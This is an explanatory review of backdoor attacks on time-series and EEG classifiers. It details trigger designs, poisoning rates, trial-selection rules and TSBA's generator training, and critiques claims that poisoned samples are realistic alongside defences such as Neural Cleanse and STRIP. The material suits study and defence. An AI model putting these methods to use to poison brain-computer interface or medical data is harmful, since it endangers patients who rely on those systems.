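# Backdoor attacks on time series and EEG with generated poisoned samples, and how closely the samples match real data

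## Background: backdoors, time series, EEG and generative networks

A backdoor attack makes a machine-learning model assign inputs that carry a hidden signal (the trigger) to a class the attacker chose (the target class). The model behaves normally on other inputs. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack for image classifiers. Its street-sign model classified ordinary signs correctly but classified a stop sign with a particular sticker as a speed-limit sign. Researchers have since applied the attack to time series (measurements ordered in time, such as stock prices, temperatures or heart rhythms) and to the electroencephalogram (EEG), a multi-channel recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp.

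Backdoor attacks on EEG matter because brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) turn brain signals into commands or diagnoses. Meng, Huang and colleagues built the first backdoor for such a system in *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* (2020). They say attacks on BCIs could, for example, make a wheelchair or exoskeleton malfunction, or make a speller output the wrong letters for a patient who has no other way to communicate.

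An attacker can design a trigger by hand, but some newer attacks train a neural network, called a trigger generator, to produce a different trigger for each input. Researchers often call these attacks GAN-based, after generative adversarial networks, which imitate real data, and often describe the altered data as realistic. Realism would help an attacker, because a defender could look for differences between altered and genuine data. But a high attack success rate is not evidence that the altered data are realistic, so success and realism need separate tests.

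### A small example

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 short EEG recordings, or trials, from people who imagined moving either the right hand or both feet. Each trial is labeled with the movement the person imagined. An attacker takes 50 of the right-hand trials, adds the same faint wave to each, and changes their labels to "both feet". These 50 trials are the poisoned samples, and the poisoning rate, their share of the training data, is 5%.

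The laboratory then trains a classifier on all 1,000 trials. Training adjusts the model's weights so that its outputs match the labels as often as possible. For the 950 untouched trials, the ordinary features of brain activity are enough. In the other 50, those features indicate the right hand but the label reads "both feet", and the one thing these trials share is the wave. The model can reduce its error by also learning to output "both feet" whenever the wave is present. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, take the success of such attacks as a sign that neural networks have spare capacity to learn such a rule.

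Next the laboratory tests the model on 200 fresh trials, and it gets 130 right. That is about what a model trained on untouched data would manage, so nothing looks wrong. Later the attacker adds the wave to 100 fresh right-hand trials, which makes them triggered inputs, and the model answers "both feet" for 90 of them. (All these figures are invented.)

Two measures summarise the result. Clean accuracy (CA) is the model's accuracy on unaltered inputs, here 65%. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class, here 90%. Write *f′* for the backdoored model, *x* for an input with true class *y*, *x′* for the same input with the trigger, and *y*ₜ for the target class. Then

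$$\text{CA} = \Pr[f'(x) = y], \qquad \text{ASR} = \Pr[f'(x') = y_t \mid y \neq y_t].$$

The condition at the end of the second formula restricts ASR to trials from outside the target class, as Meng and colleagues do. A trial already in the target class would count as a success even if the trigger did nothing. Ordinary classification errors also inflate ASR. A model that is right 65% of the time might assign 35 of the 100 right-hand trials to "both feet" with no trigger. ASR therefore needs a baseline, which Meng and colleagues supply by adding their trigger to the inputs of models trained only on clean data.

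That baseline matters even more for trigger generators. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues distinguish backdoors from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered specifically to fool an unmodified model. They say an adversarial alteration works on only one image and needs no tampering with the model, while a backdoor trigger works on any input but only if the model has the backdoor. A trigger generator blurs this distinction because its triggers are tailored too. If they also fool a clean model, part of the reported ASR is not due to a backdoor.

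Poisoning rates also need careful reading because they depend on the denominator. In one experiment, Meng and colleagues added 160 poisoned trials to 1,664 clean ones. They divide by the number of clean trials, which gives 9.6%, but poisoned trials made up 8.8% of all the trials the model trained on.

### Dirty and clean labels

The attack in the example is a dirty-label attack, because the attacker relabelled the poisoned samples as the target class. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned samples keep their true labels, so the attacker would add the wave to 50 trials whose true label is "both feet". This is harder to make work because the ordinary features already lead to the right answer, and training does little to make the model rely on the wave. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) first alters the chosen examples slightly to make them harder to classify, then adds the trigger as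 an easier cue.

Clean-label attacks generally need a higher poisoning rate and still reach a lower ASR, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), but they are harder to notice. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out that dirty-label attacks require access to the labelling process, and that anyone checking the samples by hand is likely to notice the wrong labels. This second point is weaker for EEG than for photographs, where anyone can see that a picture labelled "bird" shows an aeroplane. Meng and colleagues note that it is hard to tell by eye whether an EEG signal is valid, and that users usually do not look at the raw signals.

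### What the attacker controls

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series*, distinguish three positions an attacker can occupy.

An attacker may control training when the victim hires a cloud service to train a model or downloads a trained one. In either case, the victim never sees the training. In the version that Gu and colleagues describe, the victim tests the model on data the attacker does not have and accepts it if its accuracy is high enough. A backdoored model passes this test because it does well on clean inputs.

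An attacker may instead supply only some of the data that the victim gathers for training, and not interfere with the training itself. For EEG, Meng and colleagues suggest that the attacker could be someone who helps collect or process the recordings, or someone who publishes a poisoned dataset for others to use.

An attacker can also edit a finished model without using poisoned data. The edit can change the model's weights or its architecture, for example by using a malicious activation function (the formula that turns a neuron's input into its output). *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the closing report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes both kinds of change.

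Whether a defender can inspect the poisoned samples depends on whether the attacker controls training or only supplies data. An attacker who controls training can keep the samples private, so it hardly matters whether they look real, and only the triggered inputs have to escape notice. An attacker who supplies data exposes both the poisoned samples and the triggered inputs, and the victim has time to inspect the training set. Claims that poisoned samples are realistic therefore matter most when the attacker only supplies data. Results from attacks that control training do not necessarily apply to this case, because those attackers can also adjust the model and the trigger generator to each other.

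### Time series and EEG trials

Most research on backdoors deals with images, and time series differ from images in ways that affect both attackers and defenders. For example, a small 32 by 32 pixel colour picture contains 3,072 numbers, while a single-channel time series may contain a few hundred. Jiang and colleagues argue that having fewer dimensions and less freedom makes a fixed pattern more noticeable and a high ASR harder to reach without giving up stealth.

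The argument fits single-channel series better than EEG, where a typical trial contains thousands of values. In the motor-imagery dataset that Meng and colleagues used (the same hand-or-feet task as in the example), 15 electrodes each recorded 512 values per second. The researchers reduced this to 128 per second and applied a band-pass filter, which keeps only a chosen range of frequencies, here 8 to 30 hertz. They then kept the stretch from 2.5 to 4.25 seconds after the prompt and standardised the values. The classifier receives a table of 15 channels by 224 time points, or 3,360 numbers. Trials in another of their datasets, with 56 channels, contain about 9,300. An EEG trial therefore has at least as many numbers as a small picture, although they are far from independent because electrodes close together pick up much of the same activity.

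Time series are also ordered, and a live signal reaches the attacker one value at a time, whereas a photograph arrives complete. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing*, observe that many attacks on EEG models need the complete trial before they can compute an alteration, and need its exact starting time for best results. Similarly, any trigger generator that takes a whole trial as input can poison stored data but cannot compute a trigger for a recording that is still in progress.

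The third difference is the spectrum, which is how a signal's strength is distributed over frequencies. Images have spectra too, but in EEG the spectrum often carries the information the classifier needs. Habashi, Azab and colleagues (2023), in *Generative adversarial networks in EEG analysis*, explain that imagined movement weakens the rhythms at 8 to 12 and 18 to 26 hertz, while relaxation strengthens them. A change that is barely visible in the plotted waveform can still leave a conspicuous peak in the spectrum. Routine filtering also limits the attacker, because an 8 to 30 hertz filter removes most of a 50 hertz trigger.

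Such filtering is routine because EEG has a low signal-to-noise ratio, meaning the activity of interest is weak compared with everything else the electrodes record. Habashi and colleagues add that the signal varies between people, and even between sessions with the same person. On the motor-imagery data, models that Meng and colleagues trained without poisoning reached only 54 to 63% accuracy on people they had not trained on, where guessing would give 50%. This variation makes an alteration harder to notice. It also makes "realistic" hard to define, since a genuine trial from one person may look odd beside another person's.

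### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a generator trained against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated data from real data. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed the method. The generator *G* turns random numbers *z* into an artificial sample *G(z)*. The discriminator *D* takes a sample and outputs the probability that it is real. The two networks train on a single objective:

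$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here 𝔼 denotes an average, over real samples in the first term and over generated samples in the second. The first term is high when the discriminator gives real samples a probability of being real near 1, and the second is high when it gives generated samples a probability near 0. Training the discriminator raises the sum, while training the generator lowers it. The generator appears only in the second term, so it can lower the sum only by producing samples that the discriminator rates as real.

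For a fixed generator, Goodfellow and colleagues show that the best possible discriminator outputs

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)},$$

where *p*_data and *p*_g are the distributions of real and generated samples. Where real samples are three times as common as generated ones, for instance, the output is 0.75. With this discriminator in place, the generator's objective becomes −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, a measure of difference that is zero only when they are identical. At the optimum the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly, and the discriminator outputs one half everywhere.

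The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its best state at every step. In practice, training alternates between small updates to each network. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that the classical conditions for global convergence do not hold with real neural networks. A well-known failure is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of sample that may each be convincing but do not cover the variety of the data.

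In a GAN, the discriminator compares generated samples with real data. A trigger generator takes a genuine trial and returns a trigger that makes the classifier output the target class. An attacker can train it on the classifier's error alone, with a cap on the size of the trigger, but then only the cap keeps the poisoned samples close to real recordings. Adding a discriminator would reward resemblance to real recordings, though the generator would then have to trade resemblance against attack success. A reader can therefore check whether an attack is GAN-based by looking for a discriminator in the training objective. For example, Jiang and colleagues write that their attack, TSBA, uses GANs, and a reader can check this in its training algorithm.

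### Four meanings of stealthiness

Stealthiness is how hard an attack is to notice, but the term doesn't specify who is checking or what test they use. Papers use it for four different properties, and an attack can have some without the others.

Matching real data closely often means that the poisoned sample differs only slightly from the original. The attacker can guarantee this by clipping the trigger at a fixed amplitude. Percentages for trigger size are not comparable across papers, because Jiang and colleagues cap the trigger at 10% of the signal's minimum-to-maximum range, whereas Meng and colleagues express its size relative to the signal's standard deviation.

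It can also mean that the altered signal looks natural to an expert. Only experts can judge this, and few studies ask them. Wu and colleagues describe a study of heart recordings (ECG) that did. A medicine specialist and a specialist in cardiac electrophysiology could not see the alterations, which changed the classifier's diagnosis in 74% of the recordings it had got right. The attack altered inputs to a finished model and planted no backdoor, and only two specialists checked the recordings. Still, the study tested whether the alterations were visible to experts, which a figure with two overlapping curves does not do.

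Matching the real distribution is a stricter requirement that applies to the whole set of samples. If the faint wave from the example occurs at the same moment in all 50 poisoned trials, averaging them shrinks the unrelated background activity about sevenfold and leaves the wave at full height. The set is then easy to tell from a clean one, even though each alteration is tiny. One exact measure of this mismatch is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Nobody can compute it directly for EEG, so researchers who generate artificial EEG use substitutes. Habashi and colleagues report that one team found a popular score borrowed from image generation uninformative about signal quality and relied on several distance measures together.

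Finally, a paper may call an attack stealthy because it evades a defence. That result covers only the defence and settings tested. Evading a defence can also conflict with keeping the alteration small, since Neural Cleanse looks for unusually small triggers.

### Five general defences

Later tests of attacks on time series use five defences that researchers developed mainly on images. The defences differ in whether the defender needs the training data, the trained model or the incoming inputs. Reese and colleagues found that a detection technique that works well in one domain often fails in another, so an EEG attack may get past these defences partly because they are poorly suited to EEG.

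*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) reports that poisoned samples leave a trace in a trained model's internal representations. To filter them out, the defender finds the direction in which each class's representations vary most and removes the training examples that lie farthest out along it.

Neural Cleanse examines the trained model. For each class, Wang and colleagues search for the smallest change that would make the model classify inputs from all other classes as that class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the rest, they flag the model as backdoored and take that class as the target.

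In Fine-Pruning, Liu and colleagues try to repair the model by removing the neurons that respond least to clean inputs, because backdoors tend to use neurons that are dormant on clean inputs. They then briefly retrain the model on clean data to weaken backdoors that an attacker has deliberately placed in neurons that clean inputs activate.

Adversarial Neuron Pruning, from *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021), also removes neurons. The defender selects those where small, deliberately harmful changes to the weights cause the most errors, assuming that these neurons carry the backdoor.

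*STRIP* (2019) checks inputs for triggers while the model is in use. It overlays each incoming input with many randomly chosen clean ones and measures how much the model's predictions vary. Predictions for an ordinary input vary widely, but a strong trigger keeps forcing the target class, so STRIP flags inputs whose predictions hardly vary.

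## Fixed pulses and optimised triggers: the attacks before trigger generators

The first backdoor attack on EEG had no trigger generator. Meng and colleagues used a narrow period pulse, a signal that jumps to a fixed height for a moment, drops back to zero and then repeats. Its amplitude *a* is the height of the jump, its period *T* is the time from one jump to the next, and its duty cycle *d* is the share of each period during which the signal is on. The phase *φ* sets when the first pulse arrives:

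$$N(t) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } nT + \varphi \le t < nT + \varphi + dT \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad n = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

The main experiments used a period of 0.2 seconds and a duty cycle of 10%, which gives five 20-millisecond pulses a second. A 1.75-second motor-imagery trial contains eight or nine pulses. At 128 values per second, each pulse covers only two or three values.

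### Inserting the pulse during a recording

Earlier attacks on EEG altered the inputs to a trained model. Meng and colleagues argue that these attacks would be hard to carry out because the attacker has to compute a different alteration for each channel and trial, then insert it between the preprocessing and the classifier, which may be parts of the same program. A pulse is much easier to produce, and it resembles interference that EEG equipment picks up anyway. In the 2023 journal version of their paper, Meng and colleagues suggest creating it with electromagnetic interference near the electrodes, much as mains power adds a 50 or 60 hertz hum to recordings. They leave this to future research and used public datasets in their experiments, so the claim that an attacker can insert the pulse during recording is plausible but untested.

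The attacker also does not need to know when a trial starts. A BCI cuts the incoming signal into trials, and an attacker who cannot see the cuts cannot control where in a trial the pulses land. Meng and colleagues therefore give each poisoned training sample a random phase between 0 and 0.8*T*, so the position of the pulses varies while the label stays the same. The classifier then learns to respond to the pulses wherever they occur. With random phases, ASR stayed far above the baseline on all of their three datasets.

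The pulse used at test time does not have to match the training pulse exactly either. On one dataset, pulses with amplitudes of 0.4% to 1.0% of the signal's standard deviation worked about equally well. Periods of 0.1 and 0.2 seconds were largely interchangeable, although a period of one second gave lower ASR on the other two datasets. This tolerance helps an attacker with imprecise equipment. It may also help a defender, who could activate the backdoor without knowing the exact trigger.

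### How well the pulse works

Besides the motor-imagery data, Meng and colleagues used two datasets of EEG responses to events on a screen. In the error-related negativity (ERN) data, 16 people saw feedback from a speller, and the classifier decides whether the feedback was good or bad. In the P300 data, eight people watched flashing images, and the classifier decides whether an image was the one they were looking for. The target classes were "good feedback" for ERN, "both feet" for motor imagery and "target image" for P300.

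The poisoned samples all came from one person, the clean training data from others, and the test data from someone in neither group. This is a demanding test because the backdoor has to work on a new person's EEG. There was about one poisoned trial for every ten clean ones. In the motor-imagery experiment, the poisoned set was all 160 of one person's trials, labelled "both feet". Half of them were already "both feet" trials, so only the other half were mislabelled.

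Meng and colleagues attacked two neural networks, EEGNet (a compact network designed for EEG) and the larger DeepCNN. They also attacked traditional pipelines, which combine the channels with a spatial filter and then apply logistic regression. The table gives ASR in per cent and pulse height as a percentage of the signal's standard deviation.

| Data | Pulse height | EEGNet, clean training | EEGNet, poisoned | Traditional pipeline, poisoned |
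|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERN | 10 / 20 / 30 | 2 / 5 / 9 | 17 / 77 / 91 | 50 / 87 / 96 |
| Motor imagery | 50 / 100 / 150 | 2 / 2 / 5 | 14 / 56 / 87 | 4 / 20 / 38 |
| P300 | 0.1 / 0.5 / 1 | 0 / 1 / 1 | 6 / 98 / 98 | 96 / 99 / 99 |

At the middle height, poisoning lowered EEGNet's clean accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points and that of the traditional pipelines by at most 3.8. The low ASRs after clean training show that the pulse rarely works without the backdoor. DeepCNN on the ERN data is an exception. Its ASR after clean training rose from 7% with the lowest pulse to 28% with the highest, so the backdoor accounts for only part of the 99% ASR that DeepCNN reached after poisoning.

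These figures come from an easier setting than a live attack because the pulses had the same phase in training and in use. They also depend on the poisoning rate. For EEGNet, a 6% rate was enough for an average ASR of 60% on the ERN and motor-imagery data, while a 1% rate gave 80% on P300.

The resistance of the traditional motor imagery pipeline in the table depends on which channels carry the pulse. Many laboratories subtract the average of all channels from each channel, which would erase a pulse that is identical in all of them, so Meng and colleagues also tried adding it to a random subset of channels. With the pulse in only 10% of channels, ASR against this pipeline rose from under 30% to 87%. The pipeline separates classes by how activity differs between electrodes, which probably explains why it learned little from a pulse common to all of them. On P300, DeepCNN's ASR instead fell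 from 99% to 57%.

The journal version uses a different motor-imagery dataset and a poisoning rate of 5%, so its numbers are not directly comparable. In it, Meng and colleagues plant several backdoors at once by giving each class its own waveform, such as a pulse for "left hand" and a sawtooth for "right hand". More elaborate preprocessing made little difference in most cases. Briefly retraining the model on some of the new user's data lowered ASR and improved accuracy, but did not completely remove the backdoor.

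### How visible the pulse is

Meng and colleagues plotted trials before and after poisoning and judged that the poisoned EEG looked normal. They did not ask EEG experts to look for the pulse.

The heights in the table are also hard to interpret. A pulse of 100% of the standard deviation, as in the motor-imagery data, is not small, while 0.5% sounds negligible. Meng and colleagues attribute the gap to large differences in the size of the raw signals. But raw EEG contains slow drifts that filtering removes, so if the percentage refers to the raw signal, a 0.5% pulse could be considerably larger relative to the filtered trial that the classifier receives.

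They report no analysis of the spectrum, although the pulse's own spectrum follows from its definition. A signal that repeats five times a second has all its strength at multiples of 5 hertz, apart from a constant offset. The component at 5*n* hertz has amplitude

$$\frac{2a}{n\pi}\,\lvert\sin(n\pi d)\rvert,$$

which for a 10% duty cycle is about 0.20*a* at 5 hertz, 0.19*a* at 10 hertz, 0.15*a* at 20 hertz and 0.10*a* at 30 hertz. This explains why the usual filters do not remove the pulse. A filter that keeps 8 to 30 hertz takes out the component at 5 hertz and those above 30, but the components at 10, 15, 20 and 25 hertz pass through. All four lie in the mu and beta bands, the frequency ranges in which imagined movement changes the brain's rhythms.

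The same calculation suggests that the attack could be detected by its evenly spaced narrow peaks, which would look odd in an EEG spectrum. Noise may hide them in one short trial, but averaging the spectra of many poisoned trials should make them visible. Random phases do not prevent this, because a power spectrum discards phase. The published waveforms are not enough to determine how clear the peaks would be in a full training set, where fewer than one trial in ten carries the pulse. Professor X, a later EEG attack that hides its trigger in the spectrum, uses the pulse as a baseline.

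### Choosing which trials to poison

The original attack poisoned randomly selected trials. In *Active Poisoning*, Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2023; not the Jiang who led the work on TSBA) asked whether an attacker could do better by choosing the trials deliberately. They studied transfer learning, in which a laboratory trains a model for a new user on recordings from other people, called the source domain. The attacker publishes poisoned source data and waits for someone to download it.

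Before training, the victim aligns the recordings so that different people's data become more alike. If *X* is a trial, with one row per channel, and *R* is the average of *XX*ᵀ over one person's trials, alignment replaces *X* with

$$\hat{X} = R^{-1/2} X.$$

This operation mixes channels but not time points, so the pulse keeps its rhythm and only its strength in each channel changes. This helps to explain how the backdoor survives.

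Jiang and colleagues tested four rules for choosing trials from outside the target class:

- Maximum diversity picks the trials that lie farthest from their nearest neighbour, so that the poisoned samples are spread widely.
- Representativeness and diversity groups the trials into as many clusters as there are trials to poison, then takes the one nearest each cluster's centre. This avoids outliers.
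- Minimum uncertainty trains a classifier on the source data and picks the trials it is most confident about. A left-hand trial that the classifier rates as 95% likely to be left-hand goes before one that it rates at 55%.
- Minimum model change picks the trials that, with their true labels, would alter the classifier's weights least.

The last two rules tend to choose similar trials, since a confidently correct prediction leaves little error to correct. Jiang and colleagues reason that a trigger that can overturn the labels of the clearest trials can probably overturn those of less clear ones too. They also combined each of the two rules with maximum diversity by adding the scores, because the most confident trials may all be alike.

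The tests covered four datasets and three networks, with a poisoning rate of 5%. The pulses were longer than before, lasting 0.2 seconds and repeating once a second, and always had a random phase. Jiang and colleagues calculated ASR only on trials that the model classified correctly without the trigger, so ordinary errors do not inflate it. The table gives average ASR in per cent. "Best rule" is the rule with the highest average for that network, and the last two columns show the ASR that remained after the victim retrained the whole network using labels for 20% of the new user's trials.

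| Network | Clean training | Random choice | Best rule | Random choice, retrained | Best rule, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 1.8 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 47.7 | 68.7 |
| DeepCNN | 0.7 | 68.1 | 89.0 | 18.1 | 43.7 |
| ShallowCNN | 5.0 | 27.0 | 62.3 | 4.7 | 37.6 |

The combined rules gave the best averages. Selection helped most where random poisoning worked badly, and its advantage shrank as the poisoning rate rose towards 10%. The attacker did not need to know which network the victim would use. The attack was much weaker when the new user's task also differed partly from the one in the source data. Even with 20% of the data poisoned, ASR against EEGNet stayed below 30% under every rule.

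Jiang and colleagues say that selection makes the attack stealthier because it lets the attacker poison fewer trials. They acknowledge that averaging many poisoned samples could expose a fixed pattern. The confidence-based rules may create another weakness, because they put wrong labels on exactly the trials whose true class is easiest to recognise. A defender with a classifier trained on trustworthy data could look for labels that contradict the classifier's most confident predictions. Jiang and colleagues did not use this check in their tests of fine-tuning and data augmentation.

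They also tried a sine wave with a period of one second, which reached an ASR of 98% against EEGNet on motor-imagery data even with random selection. This is puzzling, because the 8 to 30 hertz filter they describe for those data should remove almost all of a 1 hertz wave. Perhaps they added the wave after filtering, which an attacker could do by publishing processed data but not by interfering with the electrodes.

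### TimeTrojan and the question of a GAN

Early attacks on other time series borrowed from work on images. *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series* (2024) describes one of the first, which converted each series into an image so that the attacker could use an existing image backdoor. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning based Time Series Classification*, argue that most techniques from images and text fail on time series. They analysed what makes a trigger effective, drew up design principles, and built TimeTrojan, an attack that searches for the trigger.

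They describe the search as a constrained multi-objective optimisation and solve it with an iterative algorithm. Multi-objective means that the attacker has several goals that can conflict. A larger trigger, for example, is usually easier for a model to learn but also easier for a person to see. A constraint is a limit that every solution must respect.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on Time Series Classification in the Frequency Domain*, identify the search method as a genetic algorithm. A genetic algorithm scores a collection of candidate solutions, keeps the best, creates new candidates by combining and randomly changing them, and repeats this for many rounds. Every round requires more scoring, and Huang and colleagues criticise the approach for needing a very large amount of computation. They had a reason to stress this, because they were proposing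 an attack that needs less.

Later work on EEG cites TimeTrojan as a GAN-based attack, which is almost certainly a mistake. TimeTrojan uses a genetic algorithm, which improves candidate triggers directly and needs neither of a GAN's two networks. Ding and colleagues mention no generator or discriminator in their summary of TimeTrojan. Huang and colleagues also contrast its genetic algorithm with TSBA's generative model. Three of them (Huang, Zhang and Yang) helped to create TimeTrojan, so they are unlikely to have misunderstood it.

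Ding and colleagues tested TimeTrojan on six types of neural network and six real-world datasets. In most cases it reached an ASR of 100% without reducing accuracy on clean data. This is a stronger result than the pulse's on EEG, although the data and models differ. But neither ASR nor clean accuracy measures how closely the altered series resemble real ones.

TrojanFlow, an attack on network traffic classifiers also from 2022, is closer to the later attacks. It trains a trigger generator together with the classifier, so each input gets its own trigger. However, network traffic has to follow communication protocols, so what passes as normal traffic is a poor guide to what would pass as normal EEG.

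### TrojanTime: a backdoor without the training data

All the attacks described so far plant the backdoor during training. In *TrojanTime*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who obtains a trained model, for example from an online repository, but has no access to its training data. The attacker changes the model's weights but not its architecture.

The attacker first needs substitute data, so Dong and colleagues take an unrelated time-series dataset and stretch or shorten its series to fit the model. These series work poorly on their own because the model may put nearly all of the unfamiliar data into one or two classes. They therefore alter each series until the model assigns it to a chosen class, and repeat this for every class. The altered series are adversarial examples with no limit on the size of the alteration. The attacker records the model's raw output scores for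 each one, then makes a copy with the trigger added.

In the second step, the attacker continues training the model on both copies. Let *f* be the original model and *f′* the backdoored one, both giving raw scores. Let *x* be an altered series, *x′* the same series with the trigger, and *y*ₜ the target class. The attacker minimises the average of

$$\lVert f'(x) - f(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \text{CE}\big(f'(x'),\, y_t\big),$$

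where CE is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of classification error, and *λ* is 1 in the experiments. The first term penalises the new model for departing from the old one when there is no trigger. The second rewards it for giving the target class when there is. The attacker also freezes the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network using statistics from the original training data. Otherwise those statistics would drift towards the substitute data.

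Dong and colleagues tested five triggers against four network architectures on eight datasets. They took the triggers from the TSBA paper, which uses fixed patterns like these as baselines. Two of them, one fixed and one random, replace part of the series. The other three add a sine wave that imitates electrical interference.

| Trigger | Clean accuracy after attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed segment | 73.9% | 86.3% |
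| Random segment | 67.0% | 90.3% |
| Sine waves (three wavelengths) | 63.5–67.1% | 66.0–67.3% |

The original models averaged 81.8% accuracy. Even the best trigger lowered this by 7.9 percentage points on average, and the others lowered it by about 15 to 18, although Dong and colleagues say that the attack maintains clean accuracy. A victim who tested the model could notice a drop of that size.

The averages also combine very different outcomes. On ECG5000, a set of heartbeat recordings, the fixed segment reached an ASR of 100% against one network while accuracy fell only from 94.2% to 93.9%. On another dataset, TwoPatterns, the accuracy of a network called MACNN fell from 100% to 25.9% with every trigger, again with an ASR of 100%. TwoPatterns has four classes, so a model that always predicted the attacker's target class would have about the same accuracy and a perfect ASR without having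 learned the trigger.

TrojanTime's poisoned samples do not need to look real, since the victim never sees them. Dong and colleagues compare their substitute data with the real data only through the model's internal representations. In a two-dimensional map of these representations for ECG5000, the altered series fall close to the real ones, but the waveforms themselves could still look nothing alike. A victim might notice the triggered inputs, but Dong and colleagues did not test how visible those are. They leave the design of better triggers to future work.

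They also propose a defence, based on their observation that triggered samples produce unusually strong responses in a backdoored network's later layers. The defender ranks the available samples by the strength of this response and treats the top 5% as suspect, then trains the model to classify the remaining samples correctly while increasing its error on the suspect ones. This is meant to make the model unlearn the link between the trigger and the target class.

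Across two networks and three triggers, the defence reduced average ASR on TwoPatterns from 48.6% to 2.5% and raised accuracy from 86.1% to 93.6%. On ECG5000, ASR fell from 74.9% to 15.1% with almost no loss of accuracy. The defence did worse on very small datasets such as Coffee, where ASR fell from 76.9% to 29.5% but accuracy also dropped from 83.9% to 54.2%. Dong and colleagues attribute some of the failures to training sets of only about 20 samples, which leave very few suspect samples to unlearn.

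The defence also assumes that the defender has some samples containing the trigger. Dong and colleagues found that a 5% cut was enough when 10% of the samples were poisoned. But a victim of TrojanTime receives an altered model and no poisoned data, so the defender would first have to collect inputs containing the trigger while the model was in use.

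## TSBA: how its trigger generator is trained

Jiang and colleagues published the Time Series Backdoor Attack (TSBA) in 2022. It uses a trigger generator instead of a fixed trigger, and it is usually the attack researchers mean when they mention a GAN-based backdoor for time series.

Jiang and colleagues gave up fixed triggers partly because they expected a fixed shape to stand out in a short series. They also thought no single shape would suit every kind of series, since a pulse that passes for interference in a heart recording would look strange in share prices. They argue, too, that a victim who finds a fixed trigger in one sample can remove it from all the others, whereas finding one generated trigger does not reveal the rest. This advantage is limited, because a victim who can recognise poisoned samples can delete them.

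In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, triggers that overwrote 5% of a series with its highest and lowest values reached an ASR of only 42 to 62%, while power-line noise spread over the whole series reached 64 to 81%. They suspect that genuine peaks and troughs mask sudden jumps, and that a good trigger should therefore alter the whole series smoothly. Their conclusion that fixed patterns hardly work on time series is too strong, because the fixed pulse that Meng and colleagues used on EEG reached an ASR of 98% against EEGNet on the P300 data.

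### The training algorithm

TSBA uses two networks. The classifier *f* takes a series and gives a probability for each class. The trigger generator *g* takes a series and returns a trigger of the same size, which the attacker adds to the series. Both networks learn by reducing the cross-entropy,

$$\text{CE}(f(x), y) = -\log f_y(x),$$

where *f*ᵧ(*x*) is the probability that the classifier gives to class *y*. If that probability is 5%, the cross-entropy is about 3.0. If it is 90%, the cross-entropy is about 0.1.

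The attacker first trains the classifier alone on clean data, a warm start that lasts 20 passes in the experiments. Without this step, the classifier's outputs would be close to random, and the generator could learn little from them. The attacker then picks a random 10% of the series in the training set *D* to form the subset *D*ₚ. The target class is *y*ₜ, and *G(x)* is the series *x* with its size-limited trigger added.

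From here on, the attacker updates the two networks in turn. To update the generator, the attacker holds the classifier fixed and reduces

$$L_g = \sum_{x \in D_p} \text{CE}\big(f(G(x)),\, y_t\big).$$

This loss falls as the classifier gives the altered series a higher probability of belonging to the target class. Suppose the target class is "normal heartbeat" and the classifier gives an abnormal heartbeat a 5% probability of being normal. The update changes the generator's weights so that its trigger for this heartbeat raises that probability.

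Next, the attacker uses the improved generator to make a new set of poisoned samples, labels them all as the target class and adds them to the clean training set. The attacker then holds the generator fixed and trains the classifier on the combined data, which reduces

$$L_f = \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \text{CE}\big(f(x),\, y\big) + \sum_{x \in D_p} \text{CE}\big(f(G(x)),\, y_t\big).$$

The first sum preserves accuracy on clean data, and the second plants the backdoor. The attacker repeats these updates for up to 500 passes and stops early once ASR and clean accuracy peak on validation data.

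TSBA regenerates its poisoned samples in every training round, so the same heartbeat carries a slightly different trigger each time. In most image backdoors, the attacker makes the poisoned samples once, before training. Jiang and colleagues found that clean signals tend to overwhelm a weak trigger during training, so they train the generator to find stronger triggers while the classifier learns to respond to them.

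The algorithm adds the poisoned samples to the training set without removing the originals. Each chosen series appears twice, once unaltered with its true label and once with a trigger and the target label. The two series differ only in the trigger, so training strongly favors a classifier that relies on it. Because the originals stay in, poisoned samples make up 9.1% of the final training set, although the paper gives the rate as 10%.

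Because of the warm start, the generator first trains against a classifier with no backdoor, so the first altered series it produces are adversarial examples. Later rounds turn the alterations into backdoor triggers, but these may keep some of their ability to fool a clean model. Jiang and colleagues do not report how often the finished triggers fool a classifier trained only on clean data, so it is unclear how much of TSBA's ASR is due to the backdoor.

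### What the generator can and cannot do

The generator is a small network with four layers. For a single-channel series, the first layer slides 128 filters along the series, each covering 15 values, and the second applies 512 filters that each cover 21 positions. The last two layers combine the results separately at each time point. Each trigger value therefore depends on a window of 35 values in the series, including 17 later ones that a live recording would not yet contain.

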